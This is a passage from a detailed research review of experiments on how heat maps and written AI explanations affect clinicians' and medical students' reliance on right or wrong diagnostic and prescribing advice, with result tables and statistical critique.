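| Biased model, advice only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, advice with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

*JAMA research*, Miliard's news article on the study, reports that the 4.4-point gain was statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the advice without heat maps gained 2.9 points, so about two thirds of the gain came from the advice.

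With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps did a little over two points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had predicted in their registration that the biased advice would lower accuracy and that the explanations would restore part of it. The biased advice clearly did lower accuracy. The best estimate is that the heat maps recovered about a fifth of the loss, but they may have recovered none of it.

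Every clinician did the two baseline vignettes first, so practice or tiredness may have shifted all four changes a little. This does not affect the comparison between the groups with and without heat maps, because both went through the same sequence. It also cannot explain the 14-point gap between the standard and biased models in the advice-only group.

The biased advice hurt mainly by lowering specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom the clinicians correctly judged not to have it. This fits the design of the biases, all of which pushed scores up. The 11.3-point drop in accuracy may understate how strongly clinicians followed the biased scores, because the registration defines accuracy over all three diseases and the model was biased on only one. Some patients over 80 also really do have pneumonia, so the biased score happened to be right for them.

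A bias toward low scores would have been even harder to notice. Jenna Wiens, one of the study's senior authors, gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model would learn to rate women as low-risk, even those with heart failure. In this experiment, scores below 50 came without a heat map, so the clinician would have had no explanation to inspect.

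Under both models, accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps than without them, so these results do not show that the maps caused errors. The loss in accuracy came from the biased model's advice. On average, the maps were not misleading, even in the broad sense of the word. But they failed as a safeguard against that advice, which is serious if regulators and hospitals accept a risky model because it comes with explanations.

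### Why clinicians did not reject the advice

According to AuntMinnieEurope, 66.7% of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before. Someone who has never heard of shortcuts may take highlighted collar bones for a technical quirk rather than a sign that the model is measuring age. The averages are consistent with this explanation. If the third who knew about bias had regained 6 or 7 points because of the maps, and the others nothing, the whole group would have gained about two, as it did. But the same average could have arisen by chance if the maps helped nobody, so the survey figure alone cannot show whether the explanation is right.

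Coarse maps are a less convincing reason here. Blurriness matters when a doctor has to decide whether the model marked a small patch or the rib in front of it, but in this experiment the irrelevant regions were meant to be unmistakable. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the models were "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the disease, and that the team had expected participants to notice. The ambiguity about what the model inferred may have mattered more. A clinician who sees highlighted vertebrae can conclude that the model is wrong about pneumonia, or that the model is sound and the map represents it poorly, in which case she will ignore the map and still use the model's advice.

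The advice was also believable. Pneumonia is more common in old people, and an 85-year-old who is short of breath could easily have it. Clinicians got about a quarter of the judgements wrong without AI, so they had reason to want a second opinion. A score that fits the patient's age and symptoms may persuade them even when the heat map looks strange.

Each clinician also saw biased predictions only briefly, in three of the survey's nine vignettes. A systematic bias is easier to recognise across several patients, when a clinician can see that everyone over 80 gets the same high score. On a ward, a clinician might use the same system for months and learn to recognise its errors. However, each heat map was supposed to be recognisably wrong by itself, so brief exposure better explains why clinicians missed the pattern than why they accepted any single prediction.

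The online setting could have affected the result in either direction. Participants with no real patient at stake may look less carefully at a heat map than doctors who have to answer for the decision. But Rohan Khera and his co-authors warned in an editorial accompanying the study that the time pressure of ordinary clinical work would probably make over-reliance worse. The researchers note that they tested clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that other specialists might understand the maps better. Radiologists may be one such group, since they read X-rays all day.

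Selvaraju and colleagues had more success with heat maps when they introduced Grad-CAM. In their tests, untrained people could use a more detailed version of the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same answer. This was easier than a clinician's task of judging one biased model on one patient, because people could compare two networks and the pictures showed everyday objects, so anyone could see whether the highlighted area was the right one.

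### Withholding the wrong advice

A follow-up confirms that wrong advice does harm in this setting, even when it comes from a model's ordinary errors rather than deliberate bias. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with respiratory failure. They left out heat maps and instead tried to protect against harm by hiding the predictions most likely to cause it. Clinicians read that the model "defers to you" in place of a hidden score, but could still see the scores for the patient's other possible diseases.

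The table covers only the predictions that the system had flagged as potentially harmful, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Flagged advice shown | Flagged advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Left a disease untreated | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

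Seeing the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points (p < 0.001). Hiding it brought unnecessary treatment back to the baseline, but clinicians still left more disease untreated than they had without AI. In respiratory failure, that may be more dangerous than unnecessary treatment. Clinicians may have taken the missing advice as a hint that the disease was absent, although the researchers had made them confirm beforehand that it was not. The visible scores may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases.

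The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the hiding mechanism worked better than any hospital could expect. It hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were correct. A real system would have to use the model's own uncertainty to decide what to hide, and a model that relies on a shortcut can make wrong predictions with high confidence.

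The follow-up offers some support for the idea that knowledge of AI protects clinicians. Clinicians who had used decision support tools before lost 9 points of accuracy when they saw the wrong advice and regained all 9 when the system hid it. Clinicians without that experience lost 12 points and regained 3. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 points, while physicians lost 10. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their advantage may have come from medical training rather than familiarity with AI.

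It is unclear whether better heat maps, or readers better able to interpret them, would have done more to counter the effects of the biased models. In one mammography experiment, heat maps did reduce errors.

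## Chest X-rays with explanations rated for correctness

Kayser and colleagues tested all four combinations of right or wrong advice with correct or incorrect explanations. The two earlier experiments could not show what happens when a correct explanation accompanies wrong advice, because the advice in the architecture experiment was always right and the wrong answers in the puzzle experiment all came with misleading explanations. Kayser and colleagues took advice and explanations from a working chest X-ray system, asked radiologists to judge the two separately, and measured how clinicians responded. The same clinicians saw both heat maps and written explanations, so the experiment also compares the two directly. Kayser's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025), describes the experiment in more detail.

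### Eighty X-rays and four supposed systems

The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had some training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Almost two fifths were training to become radiologists. Nearly half had studied or practised mainly in Romania, and most of the others in the United Kingdom. All participants had to pass a short test on three X-rays to join the study. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to question the AI but not so much that they would ignore it.

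Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: advice only, advice with a heat map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. Each X-ray came with a short note about the patient and one finding proposed by the AI, such as pneumonia. The participant then chose "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". In every condition, the AI was right on 14 of the 20 X-rays, or 70%.

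Participants believed they were using four different AI models, each with its own name and colour, but the same image classifier gave the advice in all four conditions. One participant might see an X-ray with a heat map and another might see it with a written explanation, and each X-ray appeared equally often in every condition. This avoids a weakness of the puzzle experiment, in which the same puzzles had bad explanations for every student. The researchers also shuffled the order of the conditions for each participant.

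The team paid each participant £30 and doubled this for the best-scoring fifth. In early trials, participants agreed with the AI more and more as the session went on, apparently because they were tired. Kayser reports that this drift disappeared in the main experiment, after the team added the bonus.

The experiment had no condition without AI, so how much harm the wrong advice did by itself is unknown. The AI's advice also never indicated that a lung was clear, so over-reliance always meant reporting a disease that was absent, and under-reliance always meant missing one that was present.

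### What the radiologists rated

Three experienced radiologists first judged whether each proposed finding was present, and their majority vote decided whether the advice counted as right. "Maybe present" counted as present. They then rated each explanation from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the three ratings.

When the advice was right, the radiologists rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it. When the advice was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation identified signs in the image that would be relevant to the proposed disease. A highly rated explanation of wrong advice therefore points to something real on the X-ray that could suggest the wrong disease.

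The radiologists reviewed 160 X-rays, and the researchers dropped 16 on which one radiologist had said "definitely present" and another "not present". From the rest they chose 80 with a wide spread of ratings. Heat maps generally scored higher than written explanations, even though they used a grid of only 7 by 7 cells, coarser than those described earlier. A written explanation gives a location, an appearance and a cause, so it can be wrong in more ways. The researchers therefore compared ratings only within one kind of explanation.

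The radiologists' agreement about the advice was moderate, with kappa scores from 0.45 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On some X-rays with "wrong" advice, one of the three radiologists may have voted "maybe present", and a participant who gave the same answer would still have been marked wrong.

### One X-ray for each combination

Kayser and colleagues name the four combinations by how the explanation affects the reader. The thesis gives the written explanation for each of their example X-rays.

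- **Revealing** (wrong advice, poorly rated explanation). The AI proposed atelectasis (partial lung collapse) in a patient who did not have it. The written explanation was "Streaky opacities in the lung bases likely reflect atelectasis." An opacity is a whitish area on the film. The radiologists rated the explanations for this X-ray poorly, and participants who saw them rejected the advice more often than those who saw the advice alone.
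- **Confusing** (right advice, poorly rated explanation). The AI correctly proposed aspiration (inhaled food or fluid). The written explanation described patchy opacities at the bottom of the lungs, suggested atelectasis as the cause, and added that aspiration or pneumonia should also be considered. Participants did worse with the explanations than with the advice alone.
- **Misleading** (wrong advice, highly rated explanation). The AI wrongly proposed alveolar haemorrhage. The written explanation described opacities around the centre of both lungs, worse on the right, and listed four possible causes: fluid, infection, aspiration and haemorrhage. Participants who saw the explanations agreed with the wrong advice more often.
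- **Convincing** (right advice, highly rated explanation). The AI correctly proposed pneumonia. The written explanation was "Right lower lobe opacity is likely atelectasis, but pneumonia is a possibility." Participants did well on this X-ray, particularly with the written explanation.

These explanations contain many hedges, as radiologists' reports do. The explanations for aspiration and pneumonia make a different disease seem more likely than the one the AI proposed. Cabitza and colleagues would call that incoherence, but the pneumonia explanation still helped.

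The haemorrhage explanation is almost impossible to fault because it lists several of the usual causes of such opacities, but it gives no reason to prefer haemorrhage to infection.

### What the three-way interaction tests

The 6,800 judgements (85 people times 80 X-rays) are not independent, because some people read X-rays better than others and some X-rays are harder. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model of the odds that a given participant judges a given X-ray correctly. The model accounts for each participant's skill and each X-ray's difficulty, and estimates how the odds change with the kind of explanation, the correctness of the advice and the radiologists' rating.

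An interaction in such a model means that the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, the interaction between the kind of explanation and the correctness of the advice shows whether written explanations help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong. The three-way interaction adds the rating. For each kind of explanation, it tests whether a higher rating changes accuracy differently when the advice is right than when it is wrong. If a better explanation makes any advice more believable, higher ratings should raise accuracy when the advice is right and lower it when the advice is wrong.

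Kayser found a significant three-way interaction for heat maps (p = 0.014) and for both kinds together (p = 0.002), but not for written explanations alone (p = 0.267). According to the thesis's coefficients, one extra point in a heat map's correctness rating multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 1.34 when the advice was right and by about 0.85 when it was wrong. This would raise a 75% chance of judging right advice correctly to about 80%, and lower a 50% chance of judging wrong advice correctly to about 46%. For written explanations, the multipliers were about 1.04 for right advice and 0.87 for wrong advice, so the rating made almost no difference when the advice was right.

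The thesis concludes that clinicians notice the correctness of written explanations less than that of heat maps. That may be true, but a significant result for one kind and a non-significant result for the other do not establish a difference. The two coefficients are 0.455 and 0.176, with standard errors between 0.15 and 0.19, so the gap could easily be due to chance. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell as the heat maps improved, but this fall was not significant by itself either (p = 0.32). Most of the evidence that ratings mattered comes from cases where the advice was right.

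### Accuracy in the four conditions

The table gives the model's estimates of accuracy, as the thesis reports them. An explanation "matches" the advice if it is highly rated and the advice is right, or poorly rated and the advice is wrong.

| | Advice only | Heat map | Written explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 67.0% | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Wrong advice, all | 52.7% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 53.7% |
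| Wrong advice, poorly rated explanation (revealing) | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Wrong advice, highly rated explanation (misleading) | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Right advice, all | 73.8% | 71.4% | 74.5% | 72.3% |
| Right advice, poorly rated explanation (confusing) | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Right advice, highly rated explanation (convincing) | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |
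| Explanation matches advice | 70.2% | 72.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |
| Explanation does not match advice | 63.9% | 59.0% | 62.4% | 60.0% |

Average scores over all cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, higher than the average in any condition.

When the advice was wrong, accuracy with written explanations was 7.3 points lower than with both kinds of explanation and 6.2 points lower than with heat maps (both p < 0.05). (The rounded averages in the table put the second gap at 6.7.) Kayser and colleagues conclude that written explanations alone lead to over-reliance. But the 6.3-point drop compared with advice only was marginally significant (p between 0.05 and 0.10). In a set of 20 X-rays, six of them with wrong advice, participants accepted about 2.8 wrong suggestions with the advice alone and 3.2 with a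 written explanation.

Highly rated written explanations were the most harmful. They raised agreement with wrong advice from 49.0% with advice only to 59.1% (p < 0.05). Compared with advice only, accuracy was 4.4 points lower with poorly rated written explanations but 5 points higher with poorly rated heat maps. A bright patch outside the lungs on a heat map is easy to spot, whereas the atelectasis explanation reads like an ordinary line from a report even though the patient does not have the disease.

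When the advice was right, this reversed. Poorly rated heat maps lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 64.7%. Cabitza and colleagues call this error the XAI halo effect, and here it occurred among clinicians, with faults that the system itself produced. Poorly rated written explanations had no such effect. Accuracy with them was 6.6 points higher than with poorly rated heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with both kinds together. Participants seem to have accepted written explanations more readily, whether good or bad. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when it gave a written explanation, and 63.8% on average in the other conditions.

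Compared with advice only, heat maps that did not match the advice lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p < 0.05), and both kinds of explanation together lowered it by 3.9 points (p = 0.06). When the explanations matched the advice, both kinds together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice only (p < 0.005). The article gives this gain as 4.3 points in one passage, but the averages are consistent with the larger figure.

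Kayser and colleagues recommend combining heat maps with written explanations because of that gain. However, a hospital could not get the gain without the loss. To show explanations only when they match the advice, it would have to know which advice was wrong, and then it would not need the explanations. In this experiment the gains and losses cancelled out, and participants scored 66.3% with both kinds of explanation and 67.0% with neither. Adding a heat map to the text removed the extra over-reliance on wrong advice, which is useful if a system is going to produce text anyway, but it did not make participants more accurate than they were without explanations.

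### What counts as a highly rated explanation

The researchers split the explanations of each kind at the median rating and called the upper half correct. Judging by the published averages, they appear to have done this separately for right and wrong advice. If so, a "highly rated" explanation of wrong advice was rated highly only relative to other explanations of wrong advice, which generally scored much lower. Kayser says that the categories show relative correctness, not correctness by a fixed standard. Some of the "misleading" explanations may well have contained a fair number of mistakes.

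Only 24 X-rays had wrong advice. The averages suggest that about ten of them had a highly rated written explanation, so the 10.1-point effect depends on very few images. X-rays also varied a lot in difficulty. If the average participant had a 50% chance of being right on an X-ray of average difficulty, their chance on a typical X-ray would be about 14 points higher or lower.

The advice-only condition had no explanation to rate, so the researchers sorted its X-rays by the average rating of all three versions of the explanation. For the written-explanation condition, they used the rating of the text alone. The 51.0% and the 40.9% therefore come from overlapping but different sets of X-rays, and part of the gap could come from one set being harder. The comparisons over all the wrong advice do not have this problem, because every condition includes the same 24 images.

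Wrong advice may also be more believable on the X-rays whose explanations were rated highly, even without the explanation. If an X-ray shows patches that could be blood, a radiologist will give a good rating to an explanation that describes them, and a participant may accept haemorrhage without reading it. In the advice-only column, accuracy on wrong advice was 3.4 points lower for the highly rated group than for the poorly rated one. The gap was 12.6 points with heat maps and 9.1 with written explanations, so the images alone probably do not account for these larger gaps.

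When the AI's advice was right, participants did 7.4 points better with highly rated written explanations than with poorly rated ones. But when they saw no explanation, they still did 7.1 points better on the X-rays with highly rated explanations than on those with poorly rated ones, so the better text seems to have contributed almost nothing.

### When a true explanation misleads

These results suggest that factual accuracy, which developers often treat as the test of a good explanation, helps the reader only when the advice is right. When the advice was wrong, participants in all three explanation conditions did worse if the radiologists had rated the explanation highly for correctness.

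Checking the explanation against the X-ray does not help here, because the description is accurate. A clinician would do better to ask whether another condition would cause the same signs, but a list of true observations does not prompt that question.

A developer who improves the descriptions without improving the diagnoses could therefore make wrong advice more persuasive, though this is an inference from limited data. The same improvement would also help when the advice is right, at least where there is a heat map. Written explanations are estimated to raise accuracy by 0.7 points when the advice is right and lower it by 6.3 points when it is wrong. At those rates, they would raise average accuracy compared with advice alone only if the AI was wrong in fewer than about one case in ten. This threshold is very rough because neither estimate differs reliably from zero.

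### Preferred explanations and useful ones

After the 80 X-rays, participants ranked the four supposed systems. The one with written explanations had the best average rank (1.85), followed by the one with both written explanations and heat maps (2.05), the one that gave advice without an explanation (2.98), and the one with heat maps (3.11). Participants also guessed that the heat-map system was on average 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the advice was right equally often in both.

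Participants gave written explanations the highest scores on all five qualities in the questionnaire, including trust and transparency. One wrote that these explanations were intuitive and let them quickly decide whether they agreed. Others complained that the heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs. Some participants shown both types of explanation were confused when the text described one side of the chest and the heat map marked the other.

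That confusion may have been useful, because a mismatch between the text and the heat map is a visible sign that something is wrong. Participants who see only the text don't get that sign. The experiment didn't test this directly, but it would help explain why adding an unpopular heat map to a popular text reduced errors when the advice was wrong.

Participants' case-by-case ratings showed the same preference. They rated written explanations the most useful for deciding whether the AI was right, but the average was 3.81 out of 7, below the middle of the scale. They gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, and the difference was larger for written explanations than for heat maps. Participants who had correctly rejected wrong advice gave higher usefulness scores to heat maps rated low for correctness than to those rated high, apparently because they had noticed that a badly placed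 heat map suggests the AI is wrong. Kayser found no such pattern for written explanations.

A clinician who accepts wrong advice because of a plausible explanation will remember the explanation as helpful unless she later learns the true diagnosis. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to choose between explanations. This limitation applies to the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that mainly asked clinicians what they liked.

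Participants accepted more of the wrong advice when it came with a written explanation, even though they spent longer on those cases. They took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with advice only, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with a written explanation and 43.1 with both. Some of the extra time must have gone on reading, but participants were not rushing.

Kayser and colleagues suggest that written explanations persuade because they are assertive or sound human. Assertiveness seems a doubtful cause here, because the explanations in the four examples are so cautious. It is more plausible that they persuade by sounding like a colleague's report, which would also include hedging.

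### How much survives correction

The article's main chart compares four conditions in pairs within six groups of cases, which makes 36 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about two of these would be expected to be significant by chance alone. In an appendix, the researchers apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the share of false alarms among the results called significant.

After the correction, when the explanations matched the advice, both kinds of explanation together were still significantly better than either advice only or written explanations alone. The other differences were no longer significant at the usual threshold, including the 10.1-point increase in agreement with wrong advice and the 4.9-point loss from mismatched heat maps. The 7.3-point and 6.2-point gaps come from a separate chart, for which the researchers give no corrected values.

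However, the researchers had registered the experiment and its main questions in advance, which limits the scope for picking out flattering results. The correction can also hide real effects in an experiment of this size, since each participant saw only six X-rays with wrong advice per condition. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was lowest of the four conditions with written explanations, whether the radiologists had rated those explanations well or badly. The written explanations more likely than not increased over-reliance, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and the evidence against them is stronger when they are compared with heat maps than with no explanation.

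The study's setting is another limitation. Participants worked online for about an hour, with a single view of each chest, no earlier films for comparison and no responsibility for a real patient. The advice came from systems they had never used before and was wrong almost a third of the time. By the end, they trusted AI less than at the start. Clinicians who use a more reliable system every day might check its explanations less carefully.

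### An older model and its successors

The AI was weak by current standards, scoring 0.75 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers needed it to make mistakes, so they did not try to make it as accurate as possible. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) argue in *WeNLEX* that generators trained on example explanations, as this one was, produce text that is plausible but not faithful to the model's reasoning. The radiologists in the experiment rated the explanations for correctness, so their ratings do not measure faithfulness.

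Newer general-purpose models come closer to human readers. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers correctly answered between 58.8% and 81.3% of a set of questions about chest X-rays. Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, got 69.0% right on a slightly smaller set, 11 points below the readers' majority answer. As the title implies, a right answer doesn't prove that the model used the X-ray. *CheXthought* (2026) describes ways to test whether it did, such as withholding the image or blacking out the region that matters for the diagnosis.

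Some newer systems write far more than one sentence. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, trained a model to set out its reasoning step by step, including its uncertainty and alternative diagnoses. In their study with expert radiologists, the full reasoning helped readers check for errors, which the sentences in the older experiment failed to do. It also shortened the time they needed to finish a report and increased their confidence, though the added confidence is valuable only where the model is right.

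Better models should reduce the total harm from wrong advice by giving less of it, but the wrong advice that remains may be harder to catch. A model that describes X-rays more accurately will produce fewer explanations with obvious faults, so a larger share of its mistakes will come with a description that a careful reader can confirm. Its explanations will probably also support its answers more consistently than those of a generator that justified a pneumonia diagnosis by calling atelectasis likely.

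## Medical students given a language model's reasons for a prescription

The written explanations in the chest X-ray experiment came from a specialised text generator, and the experiment did not record what participants would have decided without AI. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested explanations from a general-purpose language model on a task without images. They asked 257 medical students to choose treatments for patients and recorded how likely each student thought every option was, first before the AI's advice, to provide the missing baseline, and again after it.

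### Fifteen questions and three reports of belief

The students were in their fourth to sixth year at a medical school affiliated with Zhongnan Hospital in China. Each answered 15 prescribing questions with five options, one of them right. The researchers drew the questions at random from a bank of 817 cases used in Chinese medical teaching and examinations. GPT-4o answered all 817 and got 73.4% right. The students scored 61.7% on a separate test of ten questions, so the AI was probably more accurate than most of them. The researchers told the students only that its accuracy was above 70% and that it could be wrong.

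Each student drew a card that put them in one of four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a single recommended answer, one with an explanation and one without. The other two saw two suggested answers with a probability for each, such as 70% for option B and 30% for option A, again one with an explanation and one without. In an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna and colleagues illustrate the explanations with a patient who has pain in the lower right abdomen. The AI recommends a diagnosis and gives as its reasons the pain, a high white blood cell count and tenderness at a spot doctors associate with appendicitis.

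Suppose a question asks which of five drugs to give a patient with high blood lipids, such as cholesterol. The student reports her beliefs three times. (The numbers here are invented.)

1. Before seeing the advice, she divides 100% among the five drugs. She puts 60% on one and 10% on each of the others.
2. She sees a score for how concentrated her beliefs are, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. Hers is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, on a scale from 0.2 (no idea) to 1 (certain). She then predicts what her score will be after the advice.
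3. She reads the advice and divides the 100% again.

For each set of probabilities, a student earns 2 yuan minus the sum of the squared errors, so she earns the most on average by reporting the probabilities she believes. If she puts 60% on one drug and 10% on each of the others, she earns 1.80 yuan if the first drug is right and 0.80 if it is wrong. If she claims to be certain and is wrong, she earns nothing. Better final answers also increased donations to patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, which gave the students some reason to care about a patient's outcome.

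### Gains and losses from the explanations

Khanna and colleagues measure accuracy as the final probability a student assigns to the right option. When the AI was right, accuracy was 87.4% with advice alone and 93.7% with an explanation, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 14.3% with advice alone and 9.4% with an explanation, a loss of 4.9 points.

These points measure the probability that students assigned to the right drug, so a loss of 4.9 points does not mean that 4.9% more patients would get the wrong drug. A student who lowers that probability from 30% to 10% was probably going to prescribe something else anyway.

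The results look quite different depending on whether the student's first choice was right. The table gives the average probability on the right option, combining the final figures with the starting ones from the earlier draft.

| | Before advice | After advice only | After advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student right at first, AI right | 85.6% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Student wrong at first, AI right | 8.4% | 74.6% | 88.4% |
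| Student right at first, AI wrong | 79.9% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Student wrong at first, AI wrong | 6.1% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The explanations helped mainly by persuading students to replace a wrong answer with the AI's right one. They did the most harm to students who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. For those students, the wrong advice alone lowered accuracy by about 44 points, and adding the explanation lowered it by another 14.

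The averages also imply that about three in ten students started with the right answer on the questions the AI got wrong, compared with about six in ten on the others. The AI tended to fail on questions the students also found hard, where they were least able to correct it.

Students with a good record on their own first answers lost more accuracy when the AI was wrong. Among those who were also unsure of themselves, accuracy on wrong advice fell from 22.4% without explanations to 10.0% with them. Khanna and colleagues call this group "humble experts" and argue that the explanations overrode their justified scepticism. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a student who gives the right option very little probability can lose very little. The researchers found no significant evidence that competence changed the effect of explanations on wrong advice. Weaker participants had seemed to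 suffer more in the puzzle and insulin experiments, but the main danger there was under-reliance.

Explanations also made the students more certain. The concentration score rose from 0.890 to 0.922 when the AI was right and from 0.840 to 0.886 when it was wrong. The second increase is small, roughly equivalent to a student moving from 92% to 94% on a favourite answer, but a doctor who is more certain of a wrong drug has less reason to check it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly reports that participants were more confident when they saw explanations, but no more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone.

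In another experiment, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations increased appropriate reliance, which means following right advice or overriding wrong advice. The increase was 2.1 points when participants got a single combined recommendation and 3.8 points when they got separate advice for each kind of data. The explanations did not measurably reduce how often participants overrode wrong advice, though a small reduction could have gone undetected.

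### The average effect and the break-even accuracy

If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases and the two effects stay fixed, explanations change average accuracy by 6.3 × *a* − 4.9 × (1 − *a*) points. At the AI's accuracy of 73%, this gives 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points. The gain and the loss cancel out when *a* = 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%. If the AI were right less often than that, explanations would lower average accuracy.

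This standard is much easier to meet than the one from the chest X-ray experiment, where written explanations would have raised average accuracy only if the AI was right in more than about nine cases in ten. The standards differ mainly because, when the advice was right, the reasons for prescriptions helped a good deal, whereas the sentences about X-rays hardly helped. An explanation of a prescription can remind a student of a fact about a drug, while a description of an X-ray mostly repeats what the reader can already see. That may explain the difference, although neither experiment tested it.

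The 44% is also rough. The 95% confidence intervals for the students are 4.9 to 7.7 points for the gain and 1.8 to 8.0 points for the loss. Combining the extremes gives a break-even point between 19% and 62%.

The effects of explanations may also depend on the system's accuracy. People who know that a system is usually wrong will trust it less, and its explanations may then influence them less. People who trust it completely will follow its advice with or without an explanation. In this experiment, wrong advice alone had already reduced the rate of right answers to 14.3%, so adding explanations could not have lowered it by more than 14.3 percentage points. With more sceptical readers, the loss could have been larger.

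If the effects of explanations for right and wrong advice stayed the same, explanations from a system that was right 95% of the time would add 5.7 points on average. But the system's few mistakes would be different and probably harder to catch, as with better chest X-ray systems. Khanna and colleagues expect better language models to write more persuasive explanations for both right and wrong advice, which would increase both effects.

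### Two answers with probabilities

Khanna and colleagues expected the version with two answers and their probabilities to reduce the harm because it shows that the AI is unsure. They found the opposite, at least on average.

| Accuracy | Advice only | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, AI right | 89.0% | 95.6% | +6.6 |
| One answer, AI wrong | 10.4% | 7.3% | −3.1 |
| Two answers with probabilities, AI right | 85.7% | 91.7% | +6.0 |
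| Two answers with probabilities, AI wrong | 18.2% | 11.6% | −6.6 |

They suggest that students sensibly discount a bare probability because it looks like a weak signal, and find it convincing when an explanation is added. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that probabilities make explanations more harmful. The two losses differ by 3.5 points, and the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 3.2 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance.

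When the AI was wrong, students who saw two answers with an explanation still assigned a larger share to the right option (11.6%) than students who saw a single answer without an explanation (10.4%), so the figures are not evidence that probabilities are harmful. But the explanation removed much of the protection that the probabilities had given.

That protection may have a simpler reason, which is that one format in the experiment names a second option, although the researchers' theory treats the two formats as carrying the same information. If the AI's first suggestion is wrong and its second is right, the second gives the student a useful hint, and an explanation that argues for the first would draw her away from it. Separate results for the questions on which the second suggestion was right would help to show whether this is the reason.

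One of the supporting tables is also hard to reconcile with the others. Khanna and colleagues count 516 answers after wrong advice in the two-answer format when they report accuracy, but 649 when they report how far students over-trusted the AI. The over-trust table is the basis for their claim that explanations increased over-trust mainly in this format.

### How far a student should trust the AI

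Wrong advice misleads even a perfectly rational reader who cannot tell that it is wrong. Khanna and colleagues therefore measure how much the students over-trusted the AI by comparing them with someone who follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Let *m* be the AI's accuracy, and suppose its errors spread evenly over the four wrong options. If a drug is right, the AI recommends it with probability *m*. If the drug is wrong, the AI recommends it with probability (1 − *m*)/4. A student who gave the recommended drug a probability of *p* beforehand should then give it

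*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *m*)/4).

The model represents the explanation's effect with a "persuasiveness weight", exp(λ*q*), which multiplies *p* × *m* in both the numerator and the denominator. *q* is how good the explanation seems, from 0 to 1, and λ is how easily explanations sway the student. When λ is 0, the weight is 1 and the explanation has no effect. As λ or *q* grows, the student moves further toward whatever the AI recommends.

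The crucial assumption is that a language model's explanations seem equally good, on average, whether its advice is right or wrong. If so, a reader who takes a good explanation as a sign of good advice will give extra weight to wrong advice as well as right advice.

Suppose the student who puts 60% on one lipid drug is right, but the AI recommends one of the drugs to which she gave 10%. The table shows what she should then believe at different levels of trust in the AI. The researchers calculated the last two levels as averages from the students' answers after wrong advice.

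| Trust in the AI | Right drug | Wrong drug that the AI recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 60% | 10% |
| 73.4%, its true accuracy | 30% | 55% |
| 75.8%, as students acted with advice only | 28% | 58% |
| 79.2%, as students acted with an explanation | 25% | 63% |

At the true accuracy, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.734 / (0.1 × 0.734 + 0.9 × 0.0665) = 0.55. Raising this from 55% to 63% requires a persuasiveness weight of about 1.38.

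A student who trusts the AI exactly as much as it deserves prefers the wrong drug. Of the 35 points that the right drug loses, 30 come from rational trust in a system that is usually right, about two from the slight over-trust that students showed without an explanation, and three from the explanation. Students could avoid the 30-point loss only if they had evidence that this particular recommendation was wrong, and an explanation that seems equally good whether the recommendation is right or wrong doesn't give them any.

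When the advice was right, students acted as if the AI were 83.9% accurate without an explanation and 88.2% accurate with one. Khanna and colleagues emphasise that the second figure is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, but the first was already 10.9 points above it.

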